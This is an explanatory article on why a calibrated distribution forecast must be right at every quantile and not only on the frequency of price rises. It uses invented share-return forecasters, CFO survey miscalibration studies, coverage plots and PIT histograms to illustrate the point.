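# Why a calibrated forecast must be right at every quantile, not only about how often an event happens

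## What a distribution forecast says, and what it means for it to be calibrated

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of something still unknown, such as tomorrow's temperature, next year's inflation or a share's closing price. A point forecast names one value. Weather reports contain both. *Point predictions and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2025) gives an example from the Swiss weather service, which forecast a temperature of 19.5°C (a point forecast) and a 3% chance of rain (a probabilistic forecast) for the village of Anzère six days ahead. Roughly speaking, a forecaster is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often things happen.

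The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, publishes both single-figure forecasts and probability ranges for oil prices. In November 2026, its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that Brent crude, an international benchmark, would be around $100 a barrel for the rest of the year. Brent had averaged $124 in October and had fallen below $100 on November 4. The single figure doesn't show how far the price could move from $100, as a range with a probability attached would. In May 2010, EIA (2010) gave such a range for US crude. With July futures (contracts to buy oil at a price fixed in advance) at $83.32, the 95% interval ran from $67 to $103. A year earlier, the futures price was much lower, at $56.35, but the interval was slightly wider in dollars, from $40.26 to $78.88, because the market was more volatile.

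### The distribution behind the interval

An interval like that gives only part of a predictive distribution, a forecast that assigns a probability to every range of outcomes. Suppose a share closes today at $100, and a forecaster describes tomorrow's closing price by a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $2. Forecasters usually write this as a cumulative distribution function F, where F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome of y or less. F rises from 0 to 1 as the price increases. Here F(98) is 0.16, F(100) is 0.50 and F(101) is 0.69. Subtraction gives the probability of any range, so the chance of a close between $98 and $101 is 0.69 − 0.16, or 53%.

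In April 2010, EIA used a cumulative normal function, with futures and options prices as inputs, to calculate the chance that oil would exceed $100 a barrel (EIA, 2010). The chance was 3% for the June contract and 21% for the December one. Each figure is 1 − F(100), where F is the cumulative distribution for that contract's price.

Reading the curve in the other direction gives quantiles. Start from a probability, say 10%, and look for the price at which F reaches it. That price is the 10% quantile, and the 10% is its quantile level. For a normal distribution the 10% quantile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so for the share it is 100 − 1.28 × 2, or $97.44, and the 90% quantile is $102.56. (For a distribution that jumps, as one for a count of goals or accidents does, F may skip over 10% altogether. The convention is then to take the smallest value at which F is at least 10%.)

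Two quantiles form a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The central 80% interval runs from the 10% to the 90% quantile, here from $97.44 to $102.56. The central 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the mean, here from $96.08 to $103.92. The 1.96 multiplier comes from a table in *Prediction intervals*, a section of an online forecasting textbook.

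### Calibration when the outcome is yes or no

Suppose a forecaster states a chance of rain every day for years. If the forecaster is calibrated, it will have rained on about 70% of the days with a stated chance of 70%, and on about 30% of the days with a stated chance of 30%.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the general version. Over a long sequence of rain forecasts, let p be the proportion of rainy days among those with a stated probability close to ω. If the forecaster is calibrated, plotting p against ω gives the diagonal, p = ω. If it rains on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the curve is below the diagonal at ω = 0.3, and the forecaster's 30% forecasts have been too high.

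Everything in this definition is something an observer can count. It does not require a "true" probability of rain for some particular Tuesday, which Dawid doubts is a practically meaningful idea, or a supply of identical Tuesdays. It is also a fairly modest demand. A forecaster who stated the long-run frequency of rain every single day would satisfy it, as Dawid points out, and would be no use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. (Forecasters therefore also care about sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictive distributions are.)

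The event rate, or hit frequency, of a yes/no event is how often it happens over many forecasts. Checking calibration for such events means comparing the stated probabilities with the event rates.

### Calibration when the outcome is a quantity

A price can take many values, so a price forecast has no obvious single probability to compare with a frequency. We can solve this by turning the forecast into yes/no events, as Dawid does with temperature. Weather forecasters had tried out statements of the form "the probability is 75% that today's maximum in Denver will be between 63 and 67°F". The interval changes from day to day while the probability stays at 75%, so we can count how many of the intervals contained the actual maximum. If the forecaster is calibrated, 75% of them will in the long run.

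The same method works for quantiles. Each day, we can check whether the outcome fell at or below that day's 10% quantile. By definition, the forecaster gave this event a probability of 10%, whether the quantile was $97.44 or $41. The share of outcomes that fall at or below a forecast quantile is called its coverage, and calibration at this level requires a coverage of 10%.

A forecaster is calibrated at every quantile if, for every level p between 0 and 1, outcomes fall below the forecast's p-quantile a share p of the time, averaged over all forecasts. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call this unconditional quantile calibration. It is "unconditional" because it averages over all forecasts at once; stronger forms also require the shares to match within groups of forecasts. The paper describes its definitions as ideals that real forecasts can meet only approximately.

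Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, write the condition in a way that makes its parts visible. On day t the outcome is a random draw from a true distribution Gₜ, and the forecaster has issued Fₜ. Let qₜ be the p-quantile of Fₜ. Then Gₜ(qₜ) is the true probability that the outcome lands at or below the forecaster's quantile, and over n days the condition is

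(1/n) × [G₁(q₁) + G₂(q₂) + … + Gₙ(qₙ)] → p as n grows, for every p between 0 and 1.

An observer sees the forecast and the outcome but never Gₜ. In practice, 1 replaces Gₜ(qₜ) when the outcome falls at or below the quantile, and 0 replaces it when the outcome falls above.

Calibration must hold for every p because a forecast can be right at one quantile and badly wrong at others. Suppose the forecaster from the earlier example issues the same forecast, mean $100 and standard deviation $2, for a great many shares that all trade at $100, but tomorrow's prices really follow a normal distribution with a mean of $101 and a standard deviation of $2.78. The forecast 10% quantile is $97.44, and 10% of prices do fall below it, so a check at that level finds no error. But only 36% of prices fall below the forecast median of $100, where 50% should, and only 71% fall below the forecast 90% quantile.

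A forecast that is calibrated at every quantile also has prediction intervals with the right coverage. If 10% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile and 90% below the 90% quantile, then 80% fall between them, and the same subtraction works for any other pair. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, state this as a general property of calibrated forecasts of continuous quantities. But an interval with the right coverage can have the wrong endpoints. For example, the interval between the forecast's 10% and 90% quantiles can contain 80% of outcomes while 5% fall below it and 15% above.

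### Why one outcome cannot settle it

Suppose the share closes at $97, below the 10% quantile of $97.44. This does not show that the forecast was bad, because the forecaster expected a close below that quantile one time in ten, and this may be that time. A close of $100.50 would not show that the forecast was good either, since it would be just as unremarkable under a forecast with a standard deviation of $1 or $10. With one forecast, the coverage of the 10% quantile can only be 0% or 100%. One outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast gave zero probability to the region where the outcome landed.

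Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts paired with their outcomes, and Gneiting and colleagues call it a joint property of the two. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on machine-learning models for tables of data, similarly defines it to mean that, across many predictions, outcomes should behave like draws from the forecast distributions.

The forecasts in the collection need not be about the same thing. Dawid discusses a forecaster who gives distributions for a very large number of unrelated quantities, such as the population of the USSR, the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and then learns that 80% of the true values exceeded the stated medians. No single answer shows a problem, but if the quantities were independent and the medians sound, this result would be almost impossible. The natural conclusion is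 that the forecaster guesses too low.

### A price rise is one point on the curve

Market forecasts often consist of a single number, the chance that the price will rise. Let F now be the predictive distribution of the daily return, the percentage change in price from one close to the next. The price rises when the return is above zero, so the forecast chance of a rise is 1 − F(0). For the share at $100, whose forecast is symmetric around today's price, that is 50%.

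The same F also gives the chance of a gain of more than 2% (1 − F(2)), the chance of a loss of more than 5% (F(−5)), and the chance of passing any other threshold. Each of these is a yes/no forecast that could be right or wrong. Someone who compares the 50% with the frequency of price rises has checked F only at zero.

For rain, comparing the forecast probabilities with how often it rains would be a complete check of calibration because, as Resin and colleagues note, a single number describes the whole predictive distribution when there are only two possible outcomes. A financial return can take any value, so very different distributions can give the same probability of a return at or below zero.

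### Three forecasters of one share

An invented market, which later sections also use, illustrates this. A share's daily returns are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2%. Three forecasters each repeat one forecast every day, a normal distribution with mean 0. They differ only in the standard deviation, with Correct using 2%, Narrow 1% and Wide 4%. The table lists part of each forecast.

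| Forecaster | Standard deviation | Chance of a rise | Chance of losing more than 2% | 10% quantile | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 50% | 15.9% | −2.56% | +2.56% |
| Narrow | 1% | 50% | 2.3% | −1.28% | +1.28% |
| Wide | 4% | 50% | 30.9% | −5.13% | +5.13% |

All three forecasts give the same chance of a rise because their mean is zero, which is a mild simplification for daily data. If the mean were 0.05% a day, or about 13% over a year of trading, the forecast chance of a rise would be 51% for Correct, 52% for Narrow and 50.5% for Wide. Changing the spread barely moves the probability of a gain because a day's average return is tiny next to its spread. Christoffersen and Diebold, in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, study whether volatility forecasts can help predict the direction of prices, and they too expect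 little effect in daily returns and more over intermediate horizons.

Constant volatility is a bigger departure from real markets, where calm and turbulent periods alternate, but it keeps the example simple because the width is the only thing any of the three can get wrong. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) do much the same in *Verification*, a chapter on checking weather forecasts. They simulate 100,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and compare them with normal forecasts that have standard deviations of 0.75 and 2.

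On a day when the share loses 3%, the return is below the 10% quantile of both Correct and Narrow but well inside Wide's central 80% interval. That day alone is very weak evidence about which of the three to believe.

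## What the frequency of price rises can and cannot check

Suppose Correct, Narrow and Wide keep forecasting for 5,000 trading days, about twenty years, and the share rises on roughly half of those days. All stated a 50% chance of a rise every morning, so counting price rises will not reveal a fault in any of the three forecasters.

Their 1% quantiles, however, are both wrong. The share should fall by more than this amount on only one day in a hundred. Narrow's 1% quantile is −2.33%, a fall of only 1.16 of the market's true standard deviations, so the share loses more than that on about 12% of days. Over 5,000 days, that is about 610 such losses instead of the 50 that Narrow predicts. Wide's 1% quantile is too low, at −9.3%. Losses that large happen on fewer than two days in a million, so the first would take about 2,400 years to occur, on average.

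### Three checks that are easy to confuse

People who call a forecaster "calibrated" may have any of three checks in mind.

The easiest check to pass compares the mean stated probability of a rise with the share of days on which the price rose. In the invented market, the real chance of a rise was 50% every day, but a forecaster who states 60% on half of the days and 40% on the other half passes.

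Reliability is stricter because it groups the forecasts by their stated value, as Dawid's diagonal does. The forecaster above fails, since the price rose on half of the days in both groups. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a more extreme case, an expert who gives many events a 1% chance when 10% of them happen. Suppose the same expert also gives equally many events a 99% chance, and 90% of those happen. The average stated probability and the event rate are then both 50%, but the expert is far too confident in both groups. A reliable forecaster's average stated probability always matches the event rate, because if every group is right then so is the total, but a forecaster can match the event rate on average without being reliable.

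Calibration at every quantile concerns the whole predictive distribution. Correct, Narrow and Wide always put the chance of a rise at one half, so each has only one group of forecasts to check, and in that group the price does rise half the time. All three are therefore perfectly reliable about rises, and only a check on the rest of the distribution can tell them apart.

A forecaster could do far better than a constant 50%, knowing the direction of every move in advance, and still get the distribution wrong. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (Brou and Luger, 2026) describes a toy market where one random variable decides whether the return is positive or negative, and a second, independent one decides how large it is. Both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The paper uses this market to show what a linear regression misses, but it also illustrates the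 point here. A forecaster who sees the first variable in advance would state a 100% chance of a rise before every rise and 0% before every fall. If the same forecaster believes that the second variable has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, then on days when the price rises, 41% of the returns land above the forecast 90% quantile, where 10% should.

### Why the chance of a rise barely depends on the spread

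For a normal forecast we can work out exactly what the frequency of rises measures. Let the forecast return r have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The price rises when r is above zero, which is the same as saying that (r − μ)/σ is above −μ/σ. The quantity (r − μ)/σ follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of that distribution, then, by symmetry,

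chance of a rise = 1 − Φ(−μ/σ) = Φ(μ/σ).

The chance of a rise, Φ(μ/σ), depends on the mean and the standard deviation only through their ratio. When μ is zero, the ratio is zero for any σ, so the three forecasters tie exactly. When the ratio is small, Φ(μ/σ) is close to 0.5 + 0.4 × μ/σ, so the chance of a rise stays close to 50%.

For daily returns, the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is small. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) puts the mean daily return of a share index at around 0.05% and its standard deviation, or volatility, at around 1%. The ratio is 1/20, and the chance of a rise is 52%.

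If the price rose on 52% of days over a very long record, solving Φ(μ/σ) = 0.52 gives μ/σ ≈ 0.05, so the mean is about a twentieth of the standard deviation. This fixes only their ratio, so the standard deviation could be 1% with a mean of 0.05%, or 10% with a mean of 0.5%. A frequency of 50% is even less informative, because it sets the mean to zero and leaves the standard deviation unconstrained.

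There is also some evidence that counting price rises is a poor way to distinguish between forecasters of real returns. *Semiparametric Conditional Quantile Models for Financial Returns and Realized Volatility* (2013) tested whether variables such as past volatility help to predict the quantiles of future returns on S&P 500 share index and crude oil futures. These variables generally had little predictive power for the median, but the results for the far tails were substantially different. Over short horizons the median return is close to zero, so counting price rises tests a forecast near the point where a good forecaster has the least advantage.

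### When volatility does predict direction

The formula also shows when the spread matters. Volatility is much easier to predict than the mean return, since calm days tend to follow calm days. If the mean is not zero, a predictable change in σ changes μ/σ, so the chance of a rise changes predictably even if the mean stays the same. This is the main result of Christoffersen and Diebold. With a positive mean, a price is more likely to rise in a calm period than in a turbulent one.

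The condition on the mean is easy to violate by accident, because analysts often subtract the average return from their data before they start. This sets μ to zero in the formula. Brou and Luger, citing Christoffersen and Diebold, point out that this step can hide the predictability of the sign.

How much volatility matters depends mostly on the horizon. If daily returns are independent, the mean of their sum grows in proportion to the number of days and the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number, so μ/σ also grows with the square root of the horizon. The table gives the chance of a rise for a share with a mean return of 0.05% a day, with daily returns added rather than compounded.

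| Horizon | Daily standard deviation 1% | Daily standard deviation 2% | Daily standard deviation 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 52% | 51% | 50.5% |
| 21 trading days (a month) | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| 252 trading days (a year) | 79% | 65% | 58% |

Quadrupling the volatility changes the chance of a price rise by 1.5 percentage points over one day and by about 20 points over a year. The frequency of yearly rises therefore carries some information about the spread, but yearly observations accumulate slowly.

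All of this assumes a symmetric distribution. An asset that gains 1% on two-thirds of days and loses 2% on the rest has a mean return of zero, even though it usually rises. Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues (2006), in *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics*, note that if this asymmetry varies predictably, direction is predictable even when the mean is exactly zero.

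They also tested direction forecasts on daily values of twenty share indexes from January 1980 to June 2004, covering seventeen individual markets plus Europe, the Far East and the world. They fitted their models on the years up to 1993, then forecast the direction of one-, two- and three-month returns from 1994 on, updating the estimates as new data came in. They compared these forecasts with a simple baseline, the share of past periods in which that market had risen, which was slightly above 50%. They scored both with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1, and with a variant that averages the absolute difference.

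Over the whole period, the volatility-based forecasts beat the simple rival on the absolute score in just under half of the cases, always by very little, and they did worse on the squared score. They did better in the calmest third of the period, when they beat the rival on the absolute score in every market except Japan and the Far East index, which is mostly Japan. In a few of those cases, their error was more than 10% lower. In the most turbulent third, the models mostly gave probabilities close to 50%, as the formula implies.

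I put more weight on the squared-error results than on the absolute-error ones, because absolute error rewards overconfidence. If the true chance of a rise is 60%, a forecaster who states 60% has an expected absolute error of 0.48, while one who states 100% has an expected absolute error of 0.40. Christoffersen and colleagues also sorted the periods by the volatility that occurred, which a forecaster at the time could only have estimated.

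In more recent work, Brou and Luger split each monthly return on the US stock market (in excess of the risk-free rate) into its size and its sign. They model the size first, then the sign given the size, and combine the two to forecast the expected return. This forecast did substantially better than linear regression on data the model had not seen, though they describe the study as small in scale, with a moderate set of predictors. In their preliminary results, short-term interest rates were more strongly correlated with the sign of the next month's return than with the return itself, whereas two credit-market variables were most strongly correlated with the size of that return. A forecaster could use information about the sign well and information about the size badly, and checking the frequency of rises would test only the first.

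For daily forecasts, counting price rises is a weak test even when the mean return is positive. With a mean of 0.05% a day in the invented market, the chances of a rise under Correct and Narrow would differ by only about one percentage point. It would take around 10,000 trading days, or forty years, for that difference to reach twice the typical chance variation in the observed frequency. Checking how often returns fall below Narrow's 1% quantile would reveal the error within about two months.

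### Adding more thresholds

The obvious remedy is to check more events, such as the share losing more than 2% in a day. This happens on 15.9% of days, but Narrow forecast a probability of 2.3% and Wide 30.9%, so both fail this check.

If we knew that the returns and the forecasts were both normal, checking these two thresholds would be enough. A normal distribution is determined by its mean and standard deviation, and only a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2% put half of the probability above zero and 15.9% below −2%. But real returns are not normal, and a forecaster may use any shape. A fourth forecaster might use a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a symmetric bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal, and scale it so that the chance of losing more than 2% is 15.9%. By symmetry the chance of gaining more than 2% is also 15.9%, so the forecast is exactly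 right at −2%, 0 and +2%. But it gives a 1.9% chance of losing more than 6%, when the true chance is 0.13%. The forecaster expects nearly five such days a year, when there is actually about one every three years.

The forecast curve F and the true curve G both rise from 0 to 1 and never fall. If they agree at two thresholds, then between those thresholds they can differ by at most the amount F rises from one to the other. Agreement at zero alone allows a gap of up to 50 points elsewhere. Agreement at −2%, 0 and +2% cuts this limit to 34 points between neighbouring thresholds and 16 points in each tail. With nine thresholds, at the forecast's 10%, 20%, …, 90% quantiles, the limit is 10 points, and with ninety-nine, one at each percentile, it is 1 point.

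The limit falls to zero only when the two curves agree everywhere. Even a small gap can be a serious error in the tails. When the gap can be as large as 16 percentage points, a forecaster who passed at all three thresholds could have forecast that a loss of more than 6% was impossible, or that it would happen every six or seven trading days.

Anatolyev and Baruník (2017), in *Forecasting dynamic return distributions based on ordered binary choice*, forecast a set of linked yes/no events, each with a different threshold, and combine the forecasts into a full distribution. They apply this method to 29 of the most heavily traded US stocks, using past volatility as one of the predictors.

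Checking fixed thresholds is enough in the invented market because each forecaster repeats the same forecast, so Correct's 10% quantile, for instance, is −2.56% every day. It is not enough when forecasts change from day to day. Suppose a share has equal numbers of calm days, with a standard deviation of 1%, and turbulent days, with a standard deviation of 3%, and a forecaster always gives each kind of day the other's standard deviation. At any fixed threshold, the average stated probability still equals the true frequency, because both are the average of the calm and turbulent probabilities. But on turbulent days the forecast 10% quantile is −1.28%, and a third of returns fall below it, while on calm days it is −3.84% and almost none do. In total, about 17% of returns fall below the forecast 10% quantile, instead of 10%. Calibration at every quantile therefore compares each outcome with that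 day's quantile instead of a fixed return.

### Executives who got the average right

Duke University has surveyed chief financial officers (CFOs) every quarter since 1996. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed 40 of these surveys, from June 2001 to March 2011. Each survey went to between 2,000 and 3,000 CFOs, and usually 5% to 8% of them answered. The 40 surveys collected 13,346 forecasts of the return on the S&P 500 over the following year.

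Each executive gave three numbers on the questionnaire: the return they expected, a return they thought had a 1-in-10 chance of being too high, and a return they thought had a 1-in-10 chance of being too low. The last two are the 10% and 90% quantiles, so they form a central 80% interval. The actual return fell inside that interval only 36.3% of the time. On average the intervals were 14.5 points wide, while the 10% and 90% quantiles of historical one-year returns were 42.2 points apart. In an account by Duke's Fuqua School of Business, in *Research*, Harvey gives 11% to 18% as a typical answer, a range that excludes an ordinary return of 10%.

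Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the data to 2017. They worked mainly with 14,800 forecasts from more than 2,800 executives whom they could follow over time. The average forecast return was 5.0%, and the average actual return between 2000 and 2018 was also 5.0%. The standard deviation implied by the executives' intervals averaged 5.5%, against 17.1% for actual returns. The intervals contained the outcome 31.5% of the time in the extended sample, and only 24.0% of the time from the third quarter of 2011 on. (The 36% figure that people usually quote comes from the earlier sample, and the matching averages of 5.0% from the longer one.)

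The width of the intervals is enough to explain nearly all of this. For a normal distribution with the actual mean of 5.0% and standard deviation of 17.1%, an interval of the average width, 14.3 points, centred on the mean contains 32% of the probability.

The executives matched the mean return, but the frequency of rises is a different quantity. The survey had no question about the chance of a rise, but we can estimate it from the formula. A normal forecast with mean 5.0% and standard deviation 5.5% gives an 82% chance that the market will be higher after a year. With the actual standard deviation of 17.1%, the chance is only 61%. At a one-year horizon, a forecaster with exactly the right mean but the wrong spread can therefore be wrong about how often the price rises.

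The match between the means is also only a match between averages, so it has the same weakness as before. It does not show that the executives expected high returns in the years when returns were high. It depends on the period too, since the average one-year return was 8.9% counting from 1990 and 10.1% counting from 1980.

There are some reasons to discount the result. Few executives answered, so those who did may be unusual. The forecasts are also much less independent than their number might imply, because several hundred executives in each survey were predicting the same return. In the first quarter of 2008 all 280 respondents missed, as the market went on to lose 47.2%, which a forecaster could reasonably have failed to foresee. But I don't think the crisis explains the whole result. Ben-David and colleagues found that even in the least volatile quarters of their sample only 59% of outcomes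 fell inside the intervals, and coverage was worse in the years after 2011 than in the sample that included the crisis.

Boutros and colleagues tested whether executives learn from their misses, using 4,643 cases in which the same person made a forecast, saw the outcome and answered again a year later. On average, executives widened their next interval by about 2 points after a miss, from 12.3 points, and narrowed it by about 5.6 points after a hit. At 2 points per miss, it would take about sixteen misses to reach the 43.8 points needed to fit the actual returns. But the adjustments shrank with repeated misses, from 3 points after the first to none by the ninth. The executives who were worst calibrated at the start adjusted the least.

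Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model of Bayesian learning, in which people who start out very sure of their view change it little when new evidence arrives. Random variation may also explain part of the pattern. If someone's answers vary at random from year to year, an unusually narrow interval is more likely to miss, and the next one will tend to be wider even if the person has learned nothing. In that case the executives learned even less than one would infer from the 2 points.

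Duke still runs the survey, and since 2020 has done so with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The panel ranges from small firms to members of the Fortune 500, according to the Richmond Fed's *About the Survey*. In late 2025, the average forecast for the next year's return was 6.3%, with a 1-in-10 bad case of −3.2%, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, the average forecast from 367 respondents was 7.8%, with a 1-in-10 bad case of −2.2% and a 1-in-10 good case of 14.2%, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026).

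That interval is 16.4 points wide, slightly more than the old average. The year that the 2026 respondents were forecasting ends in mid-2027, so we can't yet count how many were right. Between 1950 and 2018, the 10% and 90% quantiles of one-year returns were −12.5% and 28.1%. If returns follow a normal distribution with those quantiles, the interval formed by the average answers has about a 39% chance of containing the actual return, although it is meant to have an 80% chance.

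## How a coverage plot is built and read

Executives give only two quantiles in Duke's questionnaire, so we can check only one interval. When a forecaster states a whole predictive distribution, we can repeat the check at as many levels as we like. A coverage plot graphs the results, with the stated level on the horizontal axis and the observed coverage on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

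Building one takes five steps.

1. Collect pairs of forecasts and outcomes. The forecaster must have issued each forecast before anyone knew the outcome, and the collection must include the forecasts that turned out badly.
2. Choose the quantile levels, for instance 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Add 1%, 5%, 95% and 99% if the tails matter.
3. For each pair and each level, find the quantile of that particular forecast. Write down 1 if the outcome is at or below it and 0 if the outcome is above it.
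4. For each level, average the 1s and 0s over all the pairs. This average is the coverage.
5. Plot the coverage at each level against the level itself, and draw the diagonal for comparison.

Every forecast contributes to every point on the plot, even if the quantiles change from day to day, whereas a forecast of 30% in Dawid's rain diagram contributes only to the point at 30%.

### The same information in PIT values

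You can avoid working out the quantiles by evaluating the forecast's cumulative distribution function F at the outcome y for each pair. Statisticians call the result, F(y), the probability integral transform, or PIT value.

Suppose the share in the invented market has the ten daily returns below, which the table sorts from worst to best.

| Return | PIT value for Correct | PIT value for Narrow | PIT value for Wide |
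|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0% | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.23 |
| −2.2% | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| −1.4% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| −0.9% | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| −0.3% | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| +0.4% | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| +0.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| +1.5% | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| +2.1% | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| +3.6% | 0.96 | 0.9998 | 0.82 |

Narrow's 10% quantile is −1.28%, and three of the ten returns are below it. The same three returns are the ones with a PIT value below 0.10 for Narrow. This always happens with a continuous forecast. F never falls as y increases, so an outcome is at or below the p-quantile exactly when its PIT value is at or below p. We can therefore skip step 3 and count PIT values instead. At the 10%, 50% and 90% levels, this gives coverage of 10%, 50% and 90% for Correct, 30%, 50% and 70% for Narrow, and 0%, 50% and 100% for Wide. (Real returns would not be this tidy, and ten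 days are far too few to tell a bad forecaster from an unlucky one.)

The height of the coverage plot at level p is the share of PIT values at or below p, so the curve is the cumulative distribution function of the PIT values. If the forecaster is calibrated at every quantile, that share equals p at every level, so the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1.

A PIT histogram sorts the same values into bins of equal width. With ten bins, the second bar counts the outcomes between the forecast's 10% and 20% quantiles. The share of outcomes in that bar is the coverage at 20% minus the coverage at 10%, and dividing it by the bin width gives the average slope of the coverage curve over the bin. The histogram therefore estimates the density of the PIT values, which is why *Automatic Miscalibration Diagnosis*, by Podsztavek, Jordan and colleagues, calls the two graphs equivalent. A coverage curve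 on the diagonal has a slope of 1 everywhere, so its histogram is flat.

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, recommended PIT histograms for forecasts of financial returns. They argued that checking a series of 90% intervals does not show whether the intervals at other levels are right, and that checking every possible interval separately would be daunting. The PIT values test all levels at once.

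Forecasts with jumps need an adjustment. A rainfall forecast, for instance, usually puts some probability on exactly zero. If it gives a 70% chance of a dry day, F jumps from 0 to 0.7 at zero, and a dry day has no single PIT value. The standard solution is to draw a random number between the bottom and the top of the jump, here between 0 and 0.7. *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the open-source Python package scores, simulates a perfect forecaster of a quantity that often equals zero. When the tutorial always uses the top of the jump instead of a random number, about 19% of the outcomes fall in the top tenth of the forecast distributions, and the forecaster wrongly appears to predict values that are too low.

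Some forecasters publish only a few quantiles. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes this format, which the projects that collected COVID-19 forecasts from many research groups used. If an outcome falls between the published 25% and 50% quantiles, we know only that its PIT value is between 0.25 and 0.5. We can still calculate coverage exactly at the published levels.

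### Curves that are too narrow or too wide

For the three forecasters, we can calculate the coverage that they would have in the long run. Let z be the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution, so that z is −1.28 for p = 10%. A forecaster with mean 0 and standard deviation s places the p-quantile at s × z. The true standard deviation is 2%, so the share of returns at or below that quantile is

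coverage at level p = Φ(s × z / 2),

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For Narrow, s is 1 and the 10% quantile is only 0.64 true standard deviations below zero, so 26% of returns are below it.

| Quantile level | Correct | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 12.2% | 0.0002% |
| 5% | 5% | 20.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 10% | 26.1% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 36.8% | 8.9% |
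| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 63.2% | 91.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 73.9% | 99.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 79.5% | 99.95% |
| 99% | 99% | 87.8% | 99.9998% |

All three are exact at the 50% level, which is the check on price rises again. Every other row separates them.

If the point at some level is above the diagonal, too many outcomes fell below that quantile, so the quantile is too high. If the point is below the diagonal, the quantile is too low. Narrow's 10% quantile is too high and its 90% quantile is too low, so both are too close to the middle. Its curve starts above the diagonal, crosses it at the median and ends below it. Wide's curve starts below the diagonal, rises very steeply in the middle and ends above it. Forecasters call distributions like Narrow's overconfident or underdispersed, and distributions like Wide's conservative or overdispersed.

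In a PIT histogram with ten bars, each bar holds about 10% of the outcomes if the forecaster is calibrated. Narrow has 26% in each outer bar and about 5% in each of the two middle bars, which makes a U shape. Wide has 0.5% in each outer bar and 19% in each middle bar, which makes a hump.

Narrow's and Wide's curves are mirror images across the diagonal because Narrow halves the true standard deviation and Wide doubles it. Swapping the axes therefore makes an overconfident forecaster look like a conservative one, so readers should first check which axis shows observed coverage.

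The scores package calculates the area between the curve and the diagonal, which it calls the alpha score. Because of the symmetry, this area is 0.10 for both Narrow and Wide, so the score can't distinguish the forecaster who underestimates risk from the one who exaggerates it. The variance of the PIT values does distinguish them. It is 0.148 for Narrow and 0.032 for Wide, compared with 1/12 (0.083) for a calibrated forecast.

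### Shifted curves and errors in the tails

A forecaster can also put the whole distribution in the wrong place. Suppose a fifth forecaster, Shifted, uses a normal distribution with a mean of +1% and a standard deviation of 2.25%. Its quantiles are too high, so the curve runs above the diagonal. Coverage is 17% at the 10% level, 69% at the 50% level and 97% at the 90% level. The bars of the PIT histogram descend from 17% on the left to 3% on the right, and the PIT values average 0.37 instead of 0.5. A forecaster who predicted returns that were too low would have a curve below the diagonal and a histogram that rises from left to right.

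Errors in the tails are much harder to see. The Student's t forecaster from the previous section has tails that are too heavy, but its coverage is never more than 1.5 percentage points from the diagonal between the 10% and 90% levels. At the 1% level, coverage is 0.007% instead of 1%, so losses that should happen two or three times a year happen about once in fifty years. On a plot ten centimetres wide, this error is a one-millimetre gap in the corner. A ten-bar histogram doesn't show the error any more clearly, because each outer bar contains 8.6% of the outcomes instead of 10%. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* attributes this weakness of PIT histograms to averaging many points within each bar.

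The remedy is to stretch the axes near 0 and 1. One way is to replace each level and each coverage by the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution, so that 10% becomes −1.28 and 1% becomes −2.33. The result is a normal Q–Q plot, a standard graph for comparing data with a normal distribution, with its axes swapped. It also makes the other errors easier to read when the forecasts and outcomes are both normal. If the forecast has mean m and standard deviation s, and the outcomes have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the curve becomes a straight line:

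transformed coverage = (m − μ)/σ + (s/σ) × z.

The slope is the ratio of the standard deviations, and the height at z = 0 is the shift. Narrow's line has a slope of 0.5, Wide's has a slope of 2, and both pass through the origin. Shifted's line has a slope of 1.125 and a height of 0.5 at z = 0. The Student's t forecaster's line bends at the ends, which was barely visible on the ordinary plot.

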